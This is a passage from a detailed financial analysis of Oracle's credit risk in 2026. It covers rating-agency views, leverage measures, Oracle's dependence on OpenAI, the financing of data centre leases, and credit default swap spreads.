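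The agency attributed most of the extra spending to new contracts and more expensive components. The new contracts should eventually bring in revenue, but the higher component prices may only reduce Oracle's profit on contracts it has already signed.

The $42 billion forecast deficit also takes into account money that customers pay in advance. Oracle's chief financial officer, Hilary Maxson, told analysts in June that prepayments and timing effects would total $20 billion to $25 billion, SiliconANGLE reported. Without them, the forecast deficit would be $62 billion to $67 billion.

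S&P expects the deficit to shrink to about $25 billion in fiscal 2028 and free cash flow to turn positive by 2029, according to Vandit P of the bond trading platform BondbloX.

There is some reason to doubt these forecasts. In July 2025, S&P expected Oracle to spend nearly $27 billion in fiscal 2026 and generate about $1 billion of free cash flow. Oracle instead spent $55.7 billion, and its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion. S&P now concedes that it "underestimated the scale of the investments required". It also described itself as "playing catch up" with Oracle's plans (Koharki, 2026, *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*).

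### Dependence on OpenAI

S&P called OpenAI a "key credit risk" for Oracle and estimated that OpenAI accounts for roughly half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracted revenue. The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* calls that sum Oracle's "contractual obligations", which makes future revenue sound like a debt.

S&P thinks OpenAI could account for more than a third of Oracle's revenue by fiscal 2028, up from less than a tenth in fiscal 2026, according to a passage quoted in *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026).

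OpenAI needs outside investors to help pay its bills. S&P therefore thinks Oracle's revenue depends on whether OpenAI can keep raising money, which depends on its models staying among the best. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle might have to keep paying for the data centers or find new tenants on worse terms. S&P analyst Andrew Chang called the mismatch between Oracle's long leases and its much shorter customer contracts an "absolutely key risk", as Ranganathan reported in *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*.

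To judge OpenAI's prospects, S&P tracks how much it has promised to data center operators and chip makers. This measure is hard to interpret because large commitments may show that OpenAI expects strong demand, but they also increase the number of companies competing with Oracle for OpenAI's cash.

### More computing, less software

Cloud infrastructure provided 27 percent of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026, and S&P expects it to provide almost 60 percent by fiscal 2028. S&P considers this business riskier than software, whose customers tend to renew their contracts, because it requires so much spending up front. The agency also called it a "no moat business", meaning little prevents competitors from offering the same thing.

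SpaceX already leases computing power to Anthropic and Alphabet, and S&P thinks Meta could start leasing it out too. More supply would make it harder for Oracle to charge high prices when its contracts come up for renewal.

S&P expects Oracle to do worse than its competitors in a slump because it has less money to survive one and relies more on outside customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can use spare data centers for their own products.

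S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecast negative cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 for all six of the largest companies building AI data centers. But Oracle started with far more debt relative to its earnings than the others.

### Measuring leverage

Analysts usually compare a company's debt with its EBITDA, or earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. EBITDA is a rough measure of what a business earns before it pays its lenders, pays taxes and accounts for the wear on its equipment. Dividing debt by EBITDA gives the company's leverage:

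Leverage = debt ÷ EBITDA

Leverage is a company's debt divided by its EBITDA. Ranganathan put Oracle's leverage at about 4.3 in May 2026, based on its reported debt of $129.5 billion, which implies EBITDA of about $30.1 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were all below 1.

Analysts often add leases to debt because a lease, much like a loan, commits the company to fixed payments for years. They then add the rent back to EBITDA, since they are treating it as a payment to a lender. The table does this for Oracle, valuing the $260 billion of leases that had not begun by May at $160 billion. This assumes equal payments over 17 years and a 6 percent discount rate.

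| What counts as debt | Debt | EBITDA | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing only | $129.5 billion | $30.1 billion | 4.3 |
| Borrowing and long-term liabilities for leases already begun | $156.2 billion | $32.9 billion | 4.7 |
| The same, plus leases not yet begun | $316 billion | $32.9 billion | 9.6 |

The last row is a harsh measure because it counts the future leases but not the revenue from the buildings. With that much debt, Oracle would need about $70 billion of EBITDA, more than twice its current level, to bring leverage back to 4.5 times EBITDA.

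Chang put Oracle's leverage in May at only 3.6, even though S&P counts leases. The figure is probably this low because S&P normally subtracts a company's spare cash from its debt. Subtracting Oracle's $31.9 billion in cash from the debt in the second row gives 3.8, close to Chang's figure.

PPC Land reported that S&P added the $260 billion of future leases and $13 billion of purchase commitments to Oracle's debt. S&P cannot have added the full amounts at once, because leverage of 4.5 would then require about $89 billion of EBITDA, more than Oracle's entire revenue of $67.4 billion last year. S&P probably adds the leases as they begin, or at a discounted value.

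EBITDA also makes a company that rents out chips look more profitable than it is, because it leaves out depreciation. Over a six-year life, $40 billion of servers loses nearly $7 billion of value a year. This is one reason to look at free cash flow as well.

### What would change S&P's rating again

S&P could downgrade Oracle to junk for any of these reasons:

- It expects Oracle's leverage to stay above 4.5.
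- It decides that Oracle is not on course for positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029.
- It takes a negative view of Oracle's AI strategy or of the AI industry.

For an upgrade, Oracle would have to meet its growth targets, generate cash consistently and bring leverage down to around 3.5. S&P considers this unlikely within two years.

Chang expects leverage to peak at 4.4 times EBITDA over the next two fiscal years. If EBITDA came in 2 percent below that forecast, leverage would reach about 4.5. That leaves Oracle very little room to miss the forecast, though a brief breach might not lead S&P to lower the rating again.

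The downgrade threshold was 4 at BBB and rose to 4.5 with the July downgrade. A lower rating normally allows more debt, so the increase does not mean that S&P relaxed its standards then. But Dubitsky accuses the agency of relaxing them earlier, and quotes it as acknowledging in 2025 that it had "loosened" its downgrade trigger. If it did, that only delayed the downgrade, because S&P's forecast for fiscal 2027 was 4.8 before Oracle planned to sell $20 billion of shares and remained above 4 afterward.

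### Moody's and Fitch

The other two large agencies still rate Oracle one notch higher than S&P does.

| Agency | Rating | Outlook | Latest known rating action | Notches above junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB- | Stable | Cut on July 9, 2026 | 1 |
| Moody's | Baa2 | Negative | Affirmed on November 2, 2026 | 2 |
| Fitch | BBB | Stable | Affirmed on November 2, 2026 | 2 |

Moody's changed its outlook on Oracle to negative in July 2025 because it expected high leverage and increasingly negative free cash flow, according to *Moody's revises Oracle's outlook to negative amid AI expansion* (2025). It affirmed the rating again after Oracle disclosed $248 billion of lease commitments. Wealth Professional's *Oracle's race to power OpenAI puts its own credit on the line* reported that Moody's called the contract backlog "impressive" but worried about whether customers would pay. In February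 2026, Moody's warned that leverage "could approach 5x temporarily".

Its November decision came as Oracle prepared to sell $10 billion of stock and $10 billion of bonds, despite an earlier plan to issue no more debt in 2026. According to Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026), Moody's estimated that Oracle's whole AI program, including chips and leased buildings, could cost more than $500 billion. Moody's put Oracle's free cash flow for the year to August at minus $35 billion. Oracle's figures give minus $28.7 billion, and most of the difference is probably dividends, which Moody's normally subtracts.

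Fitch is less concerned. In October 2025, it expected leverage to approach 3.5 in fiscal 2026 and then fall, according to *Fitch affirms Oracle's BBB rating amid AI infrastructure investments* (2025). In February 2026, it said it could act if leverage stayed above 3.5, or above 4 with rent included. Oracle's reported leverage has already passed 3.5, so Fitch must either calculate it differently or expect it to fall.

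In November, Fitch cited Oracle's $37 billion of cash and securities and the $20 billion it was about to raise, as Eastmoney's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026) reported. Only about $10 billion of Oracle's debt comes due in fiscal 2028. Fitch expects free cash flow to be clearly positive in fiscal 2029, with revenue above $180 billion and much lower capital spending. To reach $180 billion, Oracle's revenue would have to grow by about 39 percent a year for three years, compared with 17 percent in fiscal 2026.

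Oracle told Moody's that the new money and its existing cash would last until the program could pay for itself in fiscal 2029. S&P's July forecast does not support that. It implies a further deficit of about $62 billion between September 2026 and May 2028, before dividends, while the new financing would bring Oracle's cash and securities to about $57 billion. S&P expects Oracle to raise more money over the next two to three years.

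### The case for a junk rating

Kevin Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, argues that S&P's own numbers do not justify an investment-grade rating. S&P said on a call on July 13 that Oracle and SpaceX were "no doubt outliers for investment-grade". It conceded that Oracle's current finances fell short of that standard, but expected the company to be "harvesting cash flow at years three, four, five of their contracts". Koharki objects that S&P was relying on cash flow from years it admitted it could not forecast well.

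S&P's rating relies on a forecast. That is reasonable because agencies are supposed to look ahead, but S&P's recent forecasts for Oracle have been poor.

Koharki's argument about interest is weaker. S&P forecast that Oracle's debt would rise 412 percent between 2022 and 2028 while its interest costs rose only 271 percent. Koharki says this "can only occur" if interest rates fall substantially. But if S&P subtracts cash from debt, spending that cash raises the debt figure without adding interest. New debt also adds less than a full year of interest in the year Oracle issues it. These effects may not explain the whole gap, and Koharki is right to question it, because Oracle pays higher interest rates on its newer bonds.

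Koharki also wrote that S&P expects positive free cash flow in 2028, while PPC Land and Vandit P give 2029. The two dates may refer to the same year, because Oracle's fiscal 2029 begins in June 2028.

Rod Dubitsky, who writes a financial newsletter, goes much further and argues that Oracle's ratings are six notches too high, which would lower a BBB- to B-, deep in junk territory. He calculates leverage of 9.3, close to the 9.6 in the table above, which suggests that he also counts leases on buildings that do not yet produce revenue. His figure is a reasonable warning about what Oracle would owe if demand collapsed, but it is too pessimistic as a measure of Oracle's position today, because the company does not yet owe rent on most of those buildings.

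Dubitsky also objects to counting customer prepayments as operating cash flow, because they resemble loans. Prepayments made up nearly half of Oracle's operating cash flow from June through August. A prepayment is safer than a loan because Oracle repays it in computing power, but it brings forward money Oracle would otherwise collect later, so cash flow in those later years will look worse.

Some bond analysts have been more favorable than S&P. Chalfin and Pugh (2026), in *Oracle April 2026 Forecasts*, upgraded their recommendation on Oracle's debt three months before S&P's cut. But such a recommendation depends on price, and a risky bond can be a good purchase if it is cheap enough.

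### How much does OpenAI have to pay?

Dubitsky estimated that Oracle's AI program would fall $172 billion short if customers paid 75 percent of what they promised, and $514 billion short if they paid 25 percent. Each percentage point left unpaid therefore adds about $6.8 billion to the shortfall. If that rate holds, Oracle would roughly break even if every customer paid in full, with a shortfall of about $1 billion.

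This makes it possible to estimate how much depends on OpenAI. The table assumes that OpenAI accounts for 45 percent of contracted revenue, that every other customer pays in full, and that Oracle neither replaces OpenAI nor cuts its own costs.

| Share of its contract that OpenAI pays | Share of all contracted revenue that Oracle receives | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 100 percent | About $1 billion |
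| 75 percent | 89 percent | About $78 billion |
| 50 percent | 78 percent | About $155 billion |
| Nothing | 55 percent | About $309 billion |

Dubitsky's $514 billion case is extreme because, even if OpenAI paid nothing, Oracle's other customers would have to break more than half of their commitments. But the 75 percent case requires only that OpenAI pay less than half of what it owes.

S&P's view depends on OpenAI paying most of what it owes, or on strong demand from other customers if it doesn't. The view could hold even if OpenAI didn't pay in full, because Oracle could stop buying chips and rent the buildings to someone else. But both conditions could fail together, since a slump that ruined OpenAI would probably hurt other AI companies. Dubitsky cites a Korean newspaper report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said only OpenAI and Anthropic were driving major growth in demand.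 If Altman is right, Oracle would have few customers to replace OpenAI.

On November 6, OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion after seeking at least $30 billion. The $11 billion would cover around two months of its Oracle contract. *Wall Street Is Bullish on Oracle, But Investors Aren't Buying It* (Reinicke, 2026) noted that OpenAI had also missed its targets for sales and users. But the November investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion. At that price, OpenAI could cover an average year of the Oracle contract by selling a stake of about 5 percent, if it could find enough buyers.

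### Can Oracle open the data centers in time?

OpenAI will not pay for computing power that Oracle cannot deliver, so S&P's forecast of positive cash flow by fiscal 2029 depends on most of the large campuses opening over the next two years or so.

In June, Oracle planned to bring about 1 gigawatt online in a single quarter, roughly as much as in all of fiscal 2026. It delivered 15 percent less than planned, which was still a large increase in pace.

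Dubitsky's figures look much worse than Oracle's. One of five flagship campuses is running, and about 8 percent of planned capacity is in service. Both accounts can be true, because Oracle's total probably includes other sites and the flagship campuses are mostly unfinished.

Equipment shortages could slow the rest. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey told Fortune (2025) that large transformers can take four to five years to arrive and industrial gas turbines six or seven. Oracle's developers may have ordered this equipment long ago, but a campus that still lacks it could easily miss fiscal 2029.

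Port Washington shows how a delay could affect the rating. If most of the campus had to wait for its delayed transmission line, much of the revenue that Oracle expected in fiscal 2028 and 2029 would arrive later. Delays at several campuses might decide Oracle's rating, although a delay at one campus would not.

A lease often starts only when the space is ready, so a delay would not always leave Oracle paying rent on an empty building. Idle chips are a bigger problem because they lose value while Oracle waits.

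### What is Oracle's commitment worth?

S&P also relied on Oracle's commitment to remain investment grade. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Oracle promised to use both debt and equity to "maintain a solid investment-grade balance sheet". Dubitsky mocked S&P in November for still citing this commitment, since a company can't keep its rating just by promising to.

By September 2026, Oracle had sold $25 billion of preferred and common stock, and it planned to sell another $10 billion in November, so it was offering more than a promise. At fiscal 2026 EBITDA, using $20 billion to reduce debt would lower leverage (debt divided by EBITDA) by about 0.7, several times the margin in S&P's forecast.

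The commitment would be least useful if OpenAI stopped paying, when Oracle would most need the money. Oracle's share price would probably collapse, so it would have to sell many more shares to raise the same amount. Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, has also pledged to support the merger of Skydance and Warner Brothers, and Dubitsky fears that this pledge and Oracle's own share sales could together push the stock down.

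The published evidence supports a rating near the border between investment grade and junk better than it supports B-. Oracle has a profitable software business, few debts due soon and investors who still buy its shares. But S&P's BBB- depends on OpenAI paying, the data centers opening roughly on time and Oracle's spending no longer exceeding forecasts. BB+ would be easier to defend on the figures Oracle has reported so far.

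### What one more notch would mean

Another one-notch cut by S&P would take Oracle to BB+, a junk rating. Investors call a company that drops from investment grade to junk a fallen angel, and Dubitsky warned in December 2025 that Oracle could become the largest fallen angel in history.

Oracle had $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of US corporate debt in July, more than any other nonfinancial company except Amazon, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*. The index includes only investment-grade bonds, so funds that track it would have to sell Oracle's bonds if they dropped out.

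S&P could not cause that by itself. Bloomberg uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings, so if S&P cut Oracle to BB+, Oracle would still qualify with Baa2 from Moody's and BBB from Fitch. Moody's or Fitch would also have to cut its rating by two notches, to junk.

Other investors might have to sell sooner. Some pension funds and bond funds have rules against holding a bond if any major agency rates it junk. Insurers can usually keep such bonds, but regulators may require them to hold more capital against possible losses.

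Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, said in July that a fall to junk was a medium-term risk rather than an immediate one. Tyler also thought a second agency might lower Oracle to the bottom of investment grade by the end of 2026. Moody's was the more likely candidate because its outlook was negative, but it affirmed its rating in November. If Moody's cut Oracle to Baa3, a further one-notch cut by both Moody's and S&P would be enough to remove Oracle's bonds from the index.

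## How Oracle's credit affects the loans and leases behind its data centers

Oracle's credit matters to lenders even when Oracle is not the borrower, because developers build many of its new data centers with borrowed money that they plan to repay from Oracle's rent. Lenders have put together $38 billion of debt for facilities in Texas and $18 billion for a site in New Mexico, according to BondbloX, and investors bought another $14 billion of debt for a campus in Michigan. These debts total $70 billion, more than half the size of Oracle's own debt at the end of May, which doesn't include them.

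### How the loans work

A developer usually sets up a separate company to own a single campus. Oracle signs a long lease with that company, and lenders rely on the lease when they lend the company most of the construction cost. The developer and its partners put in the rest as equity. Once the lease begins, the company uses Oracle's rent to repay the loan with interest, and the owners keep what is left.

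The lenders have a claim on the rent and on the campus, which they can take over and sell if the company stops paying. The rent repays the loan, so adding the developers' debt to Oracle's $260 billion of future leases counts much of the same money twice.

A weaker tenant makes the loan riskier even if the building stays the same. Suppose the company that owns a data center campus owes $14 billion, and its lenders would lose 40 percent of that if Oracle stopped paying rent. If the chance of Oracle stopping is 1 percent a year, the lenders' expected loss is $56 million a year. If the chance rises to 2 percent, the expected loss rises to $112 million, and new lenders will want a higher interest rate to cover it.

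As with the power plants in Wisconsin, an AI slump that ruined Oracle would make the campus hard to rent to anyone else. Section 502(b)(6) of the US Bankruptcy Code also limits a landlord's claim for future rent when a bankrupt tenant gives up a lease, generally to between one and three years' rent. A landlord with 15 years left on Oracle's lease could therefore lose most of the remaining rent.

Leasing data centers saves Oracle the cost of the buildings. But David Gonzales, an analyst at Moody's, told Ranganathan that Oracle can't sell data centers it doesn't own or use them as collateral for more borrowing.

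### The $14 billion of Michigan notes

The most detailed public financing terms are for a campus in Saline Township, Michigan, which Oracle will use to serve OpenAI. The developer, Related Digital (2026), announced in April that it had secured the money for the $16 billion project. RD Michigan Property Owner I sold $14 billion of notes, and the investment firm Blackstone put in about $2 billion of equity, according to The Star's *Oracle’s US$16bil data centre financing wraps* (2026). Debt therefore covers seven-eighths of the cost.

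KBRA (2026), a smaller rating agency than S&P or Moody's, rated the notes BBB. It described a campus of 974 megawatts, probably counting only the power for computing equipment, with four leases that strongly favor the landlord:

- Oracle pays all the costs of running and maintaining the buildings after construction, an arrangement known as a triple-net lease.
- Rent begins on a fixed date, and Oracle cannot cancel because the buildings are late.
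- Oracle has few rights to end the leases early or reduce the rent.

These terms address a concern that delayed the financing. According to BondbloX, lenders had wanted assurance that Oracle would keep paying no matter how much of the campus it used.

KBRA expects the company's income, nearly all of it from Oracle, to average 1.14 times the payments due on the notes. That income could fall by about 12 percent before the company ran short. Because the leases fix the rent, the most obvious cause of a shortfall once the campus is finished would be Oracle's failure to pay.

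The price of the notes also shows how much depends on Oracle. The notes pay 7.5 percent a year and mature in 2045. Investors bought them at 98.75 cents on the dollar, for a yield of about 7.6 percent. While the deal was being negotiated, Oracle's own bonds due in 2045 yielded 6.98 percent, according to BondbloX. Investors wanted only about 0.6 percentage points more to lend to a half-built campus than to Oracle directly.

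The tenant in Michigan is Oracle America Cloud Services, the subsidiary that sued over the collateral rule in Wisconsin, and Oracle Corporation guarantees its rent. Noteholders accepted a parent guarantee much like the one We Energies asked Wisconsin regulators to allow. We Energies' other customers would have taken a similar risk without being paid for it, whereas the noteholders chose the risk, have a claim on a $16 billion campus and initially collect about $1.05 billion a year in interest.

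### Why Blue Owl stayed out

Blue Owl Capital, an asset manager that had funded Oracle projects in Texas and New Mexico, discussed investing in the Michigan project but did not. In December 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Blue Owl had pulled out of what was then described as a $10 billion project because of concerns about Oracle's debt and spending. Oracle's shares fell more than 5 percent that day, according to The American Bazaar.

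Oracle gave a different account. Its spokesperson, Michael Egbert, said Related Digital had "selected the best equity partner from a competitive group of options", and that the partner was not Blue Owl. Blue Owl later told Reuters that its decision had nothing to do with Oracle's debt.

Both accounts could be partly true. If lenders demanded stricter terms because of Oracle's debt, an equity investor would expect to earn less. Blue Owl might then have made a weaker offer than Blackstone did, and each side could describe the result differently. This is a guess, and the public evidence doesn't show who rejected whom.

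The financing took another four months, and the developer sold bonds instead of taking out an ordinary construction loan. Pimco, a large bond investor, bought about $10 billion of the $14 billion. Relying on one buyer for 70 percent of the debt is a sign of limited demand, although it may also have been the quickest way to raise so much. Besides Oracle's credit, the project faced opposition from local officials, who at first refused to let Related Digital build on farmland.

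Blue Owl's absence is therefore weak evidence that investors will not fund Oracle's data centers. The interest rate on the notes more strongly suggests that investors want a high return for funding them.

### What a lower rating changes directly

Ranganathan reported that the Michigan funding and the interest rate on a $10 billion credit line are explicitly linked to Oracle's rating. Oracle has also warned investors that a downgrade could affect the terms of long-term commitments such as data center leases.

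| Obligation | Who owes the money | Effect of a weaker Oracle | Published trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan notes, $14 billion | RD Michigan Property Owner I | KBRA could downgrade the notes | No specific rating |
| Revolving credit line, $10 billion | Oracle | Higher interest rate | No specific rating |
| Data center leases | Oracle | Worse terms | No specific rating |
| Wisconsin collateral | Oracle's subsidiary | Must post security | Below A- or A3 |

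Oracle's credit probably affects the Michigan notes only indirectly. Related Digital describes the debt as fixed-rate, and neither its announcement nor KBRA's mentions a rating at which the interest would rise. But KBRA writes that it could downgrade the notes if "the credit quality of the lessee deteriorates". A downgrade of the notes would hurt investors who wanted to sell them, but it would not raise the developer's interest payments if the rate is fixed.

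KBRA rates the notes independently, so S&P's July downgrade of Oracle did not automatically lower their rating. But KBRA rated the notes BBB when S&P also rated Oracle BBB, and they are unlikely to be much safer than Oracle, which pays the rent.

A revolving credit line lets a company borrow, repay and borrow again up to a limit. If Oracle drew the full $10 billion, each quarter-point increase in the interest rate would cost it $25 million a year. It had not drawn on the line as of the end of May, so the downgrade's immediate effect on its interest costs from the line was small. The line would matter more in a crisis, when Oracle might need to borrow from it after its rating had fallen further.

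The effect on leases could be much larger, mainly for those Oracle has yet to sign. A developer that expects to pay 1 percentage point more on a $14 billion loan needs an extra $140 million a year in rent. It can ask for that before Oracle signs. Once the lease fixes the rent, the developer usually has to absorb any increase in its borrowing costs, unless the lease passes it on to Oracle. Oracle did not say in its warning which of its leases allow this.

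### The price of insurance against an Oracle default

A credit default swap works like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a yearly fee, called the spread, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. At a spread of 2 percentage points, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt costs $200,000 a year. Unlike a rating, the spread can change every day.

| Date | Spread on Oracle's five-year swaps |
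|---|---|
| December 2025, after reports of data center delays | 1.51 points |
| March 27, 2026 | 1.98 points |
| July 17, 2026, eight days after S&P's cut | 1.98 points |
| Early August 2026 | 2.15 points |
| November 25, 2026 | 3.56 points |
| December 4, 2026 | 3.85 points |

The first figure, from BondbloX, was already the highest since 2009. The March and July closing prices come from 赵, in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. The early August one comes from Ranganathan, who put the spread for Oracle's competitors at around 0.8 points. Eastmoney's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026) gives the November figure. The latest figure comes from BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a summary of a Reuters report. Data providers calculate spreads slightly differently, so small differences between rows mean little.

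The spread was almost the same in March as just after the July downgrade, so investors had evidently seen much of the risk months before S&P acted. The spread then nearly doubled by December, while S&P left the rating at BBB-. Contract terms tied to the rating would not have changed over those months, but anyone negotiating a new loan would have noticed a very large change.

The spread can be converted into a rough chance of default. If Oracle defaulted, its lenders would probably recover some of their money, and the usual assumption is 40 percent. The seller of a swap would then lose 60 percent of the insured amount. To break even on average, the seller has to charge the yearly chance of default times that loss:

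Spread = yearly default rate × (1 − recovery)

Oracle's spread was about 2.03 points in late July, which implies a default rate of 2.03 ÷ 0.6, or about 3.4 percent a year and about 16 percent over five years. The December 4 spread implies 6.4 percent a year, or about 28 percent over five years.

The implied chance of default depends on how much lenders are assumed to recover. The July spread would imply a 2.5 percent chance of default a year if lenders recovered 20 percent of what they were owed, and 5.1 percent if they recovered 60 percent.

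These figures overstate how often investors expect Oracle to default, because sellers charge for more than their average loss. If Oracle defaulted, it would probably be during a wider slump in AI, when the same sellers would be losing money on other investments, so they charge extra for that risk. If they expected a default rate of 1 percent a year, for example, their average loss would be 0.6 points, and the other 1.43 points of the July spread would compensate them for the timing and uncertainty of the losses.

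Demand for protection can also raise the spread on Oracle's credit default swaps, even if Oracle's finances have not changed. A bank that has lent to several of Oracle's developers can buy these swaps to offset part of its risk, because few people trade swaps on a company that owns a single campus.

In its Wisconsin affidavit, Oracle based its argument on an average default rate of 0.13 percent for companies rated BBB. The July spread implied a rate 26 times as high. Oracle's actual chance of default is almost certainly between the two.

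The December spread also makes Oracle's estimate of its bank fee in Wisconsin look low. Oracle expected to pay about 1.4 percent a year for a $7 billion letter of credit. On December 4, a bank would have paid 3.85 percent a year, or about $270 million, to insure that full amount against an Oracle default. Banks often charge good clients less than the swap market would, and they may not insure the whole amount. But banks now have a strong reason to ask for more than 1.4 percent when they issue or renew a letter of credit.

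Oracle's bonds have also fallen in value. On December 4, those due in 2031 yielded 8.47 percent, nearly a percentage point more than the much longer-term Michigan notes yielded when they were sold. A developer trying to finance a similar campus that week would probably have paid more than 7.5 percent. At 9 percent, annual interest on $14 billion would be $210 million higher than at 7.5 percent.

Brad Briner, the North Carolina state treasurer, told Ranganathan why lenders dislike it when a borrower makes such a large bet: "We get the downside risks but don't get as much upside". If Oracle's AI plan succeeds, its shareholders could earn several times their investment, but its bondholders would receive only the promised interest.

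### The notice about New Mexico

Project Jupiter is a very large data center campus planned for a remote part of New Mexico. Oracle's commitment to lease the campus helped its developers borrow some $18 billion from about 20 banks in 2025, according to *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks* (Peck, 2026).

Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Oracle had pushed some of OpenAI's data centers back from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labor and materials. Bloomberg did not name the sites, but Roytburg (2025) reported in *Oracle’s collapsing stock shows the AI boom is running into two hard limits* that the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey thought Jupiter was a likely candidate. Oracle replied that there had been no delays to "any sites required to meet our contractual commitments". That statement does not rule out delays at other sites, or delays past earlier target dates that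 were not in the contract.

In the summer of 2026, New Mexico's land commissioner rejected part of the plans for Jupiter. In September, news broke that Oracle had sent the developer a force majeure notice. A force majeure clause excuses a company from some of its duties when events outside its control interfere. The notice did not cancel the lease, but it reserved Oracle's right to delay payments. Oracle said the project was still on schedule, which could be true if the notice was only a precaution. Analysts at RBC Capital Markets thought Oracle's view of the risk had changed enough "to warrant legal cover".

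The notice affects Oracle's bondholders and Jupiter's lenders in opposite ways. Johnathan Owen, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management, said that nobody wants to pay rent on a project that does not exist and earns nothing. If Oracle can postpone the rent, it keeps more cash for its own creditors, but the developer still owes interest. If the developer had borrowed the full $18 billion at 7 percent, it would need another $105 million from other sources for each month without rent.

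Investors seem to have worried at first about both Oracle's own debt and the debt of data centers it rents. Oracle's credit default swaps became more expensive on the day of the report, and its bonds due in 2055 traded at 77 cents on the dollar. The extra yield on notes for other data centers with Oracle as tenant also jumped, then fell partway back by the end of the day. That partial recovery suggests investors thought the problems were mostly specific to Jupiter. The Michigan leases have a fixed rent date, which gives Oracle much less room to do the same there.

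Banks that make a loan as large as $18 billion usually plan to sell much of it to other investors. If 20 banks split the loan equally, each would hold $900 million. A bank that sold its whole share at 90 cents on the dollar would lose $90 million, so it might keep the loan and lend less to other Oracle projects. It might also be less willing to join the group of banks Oracle said it would need for the Wisconsin letter of credit.

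### How delays make refinancing harder

A bank construction loan usually comes due within a few years, before the developer has collected enough rent to repay it. The developer plans to replace it with a longer loan once the campus is finished and Oracle is paying rent. The new lenders base the size of that loan on the rent, the years left on the lease and the interest rate they want, which depends on Oracle's credit at the time.

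The example below uses invented numbers similar to Michigan's. A developer owes its banks $14 billion. Its 17-year lease brings in $1.7 billion of rent a year, and new lenders want the rent to be 1.14 times the yearly payments on their loan. If the campus opens a year late, the developer loses a year of rent and adds a year of unpaid 7.5 percent interest to its debt.

| Situation | Interest rate on new loan | Owed to the banks | New loan the rent can support | Gap |
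|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time, Oracle's credit unchanged | 7.5 percent | $14.0 billion | $14.1 billion | None |
| On time, Oracle's credit weaker | 9 percent | $14.0 billion | $12.7 billion | $1.3 billion |
| One year late, credit unchanged | 7.5 percent | $15.05 billion | $13.6 billion | $1.4 billion |
| One year late, credit weaker | 9 percent | $15.05 billion | $12.4 billion | $2.7 billion |

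The developer would have to get the missing money from its owners, persuade the banks to wait, or take out a more expensive second loan. If the lease ran for a full 17 years from the late opening, the gap in the last case would shrink to about $2.3 billion.

A delay can also weaken Oracle's own credit. Lindsay Tyler of Morgan Stanley cited "execution and monetization," which in practice mean finishing the data centers and earning money from them, as reasons to take the risk of a junk rating seriously. Alex Haissl of Rothschild & Co Redburn, who recommends selling Oracle's shares, complained that the market still assumes the data centers will open on time. If delays at several campuses lowered Oracle's rating, even a developer that had finished on schedule could face a higher interest rate when it refinanced.

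The Michigan project avoids most of this risk because its notes run until 2045 and KBRA does not expect their repayment to depend on Oracle renewing its leases. Construction could still run into problems before the four buildings are finished, which KBRA expects to happen between December 2026 and January 2028. But the budget includes a reserve of about 12.4 percent, Related Digital's parent company provides a limited guarantee during construction, and rent is due to start well after the planned completion dates.

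Jupiter's bank loans are probably more exposed. The same is probably true of any construction loan for Port Washington that comes due before the delayed transmission line is ready, unless Oracle has to pay rent during the delay.

### How Oracle has answered doubts about its funding

Oracle's most successful attempt to calm investors came on February 1, when it announced that it would raise about $25 billion of equity during the year as well as new debt. The next day, its $25 billion bond sale drew record demand, and its existing bonds and shares rose for most of the day, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026). But by March 27, Oracle's credit default swap spread had reached a new record.

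Most of the equity came from a program that let Oracle gradually sell up to $20 billion of new shares at market prices. At the early August price of $129, Oracle would have to sell 155 million shares to raise $20 billion, about twice as many as at the June price.

In November, Oracle said it had fully secured the capital for its current round of AI investment. Scott (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts Over $300 Billion OpenAI Computing Deal*, reported that the company had completed a final capital raise that month. Oracle had capped additional fundraising in the markets at $20 billion through fiscal 2030, half in shares and half in debt. It expects free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and to exceed $30 billion in fiscal 2029.

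The limit constrains Oracle's borrowing if the company keeps to it, but it does not cover every kind of credit. Oracle can still issue new bonds to replace old ones. Its plan also includes vendor financing, a form of credit in which suppliers let a customer pay over time, so Oracle does not have to raise the money in the markets. The limit also excludes what developers borrow against Oracle's leases. Oracle could therefore have enough money for servers and still have to wait for a campus because the developer has run out of funds.

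Oracle also pointed to progress on construction. Its campus in Abilene, Texas, is nearly complete, and another Texas site, in Shackelford County, has all its permits. Finished buildings should reassure lenders more than a funding plan can, because they remove the risk of delay.

The spread kept rising after the November statement. It set a record within days and another on December 4, when Oracle's shares fell 7.8 percent after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20 percent. Oracle can raise cash and finish buildings, but it has little control over whether its largest customer can afford to use them.

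## How other states protect customers from the same risk

When Wisconsin adopted its tariff, regulators across the country were writing similar ones. According to reports in July 2026, 24 states had special terms for very large electricity users. In *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs*, Lindemann and Haynes (2026) counted 36 states at the end of March, but they included states where a utility had only proposed such terms. They listed 51 approved tariffs and 26 proposed ones.

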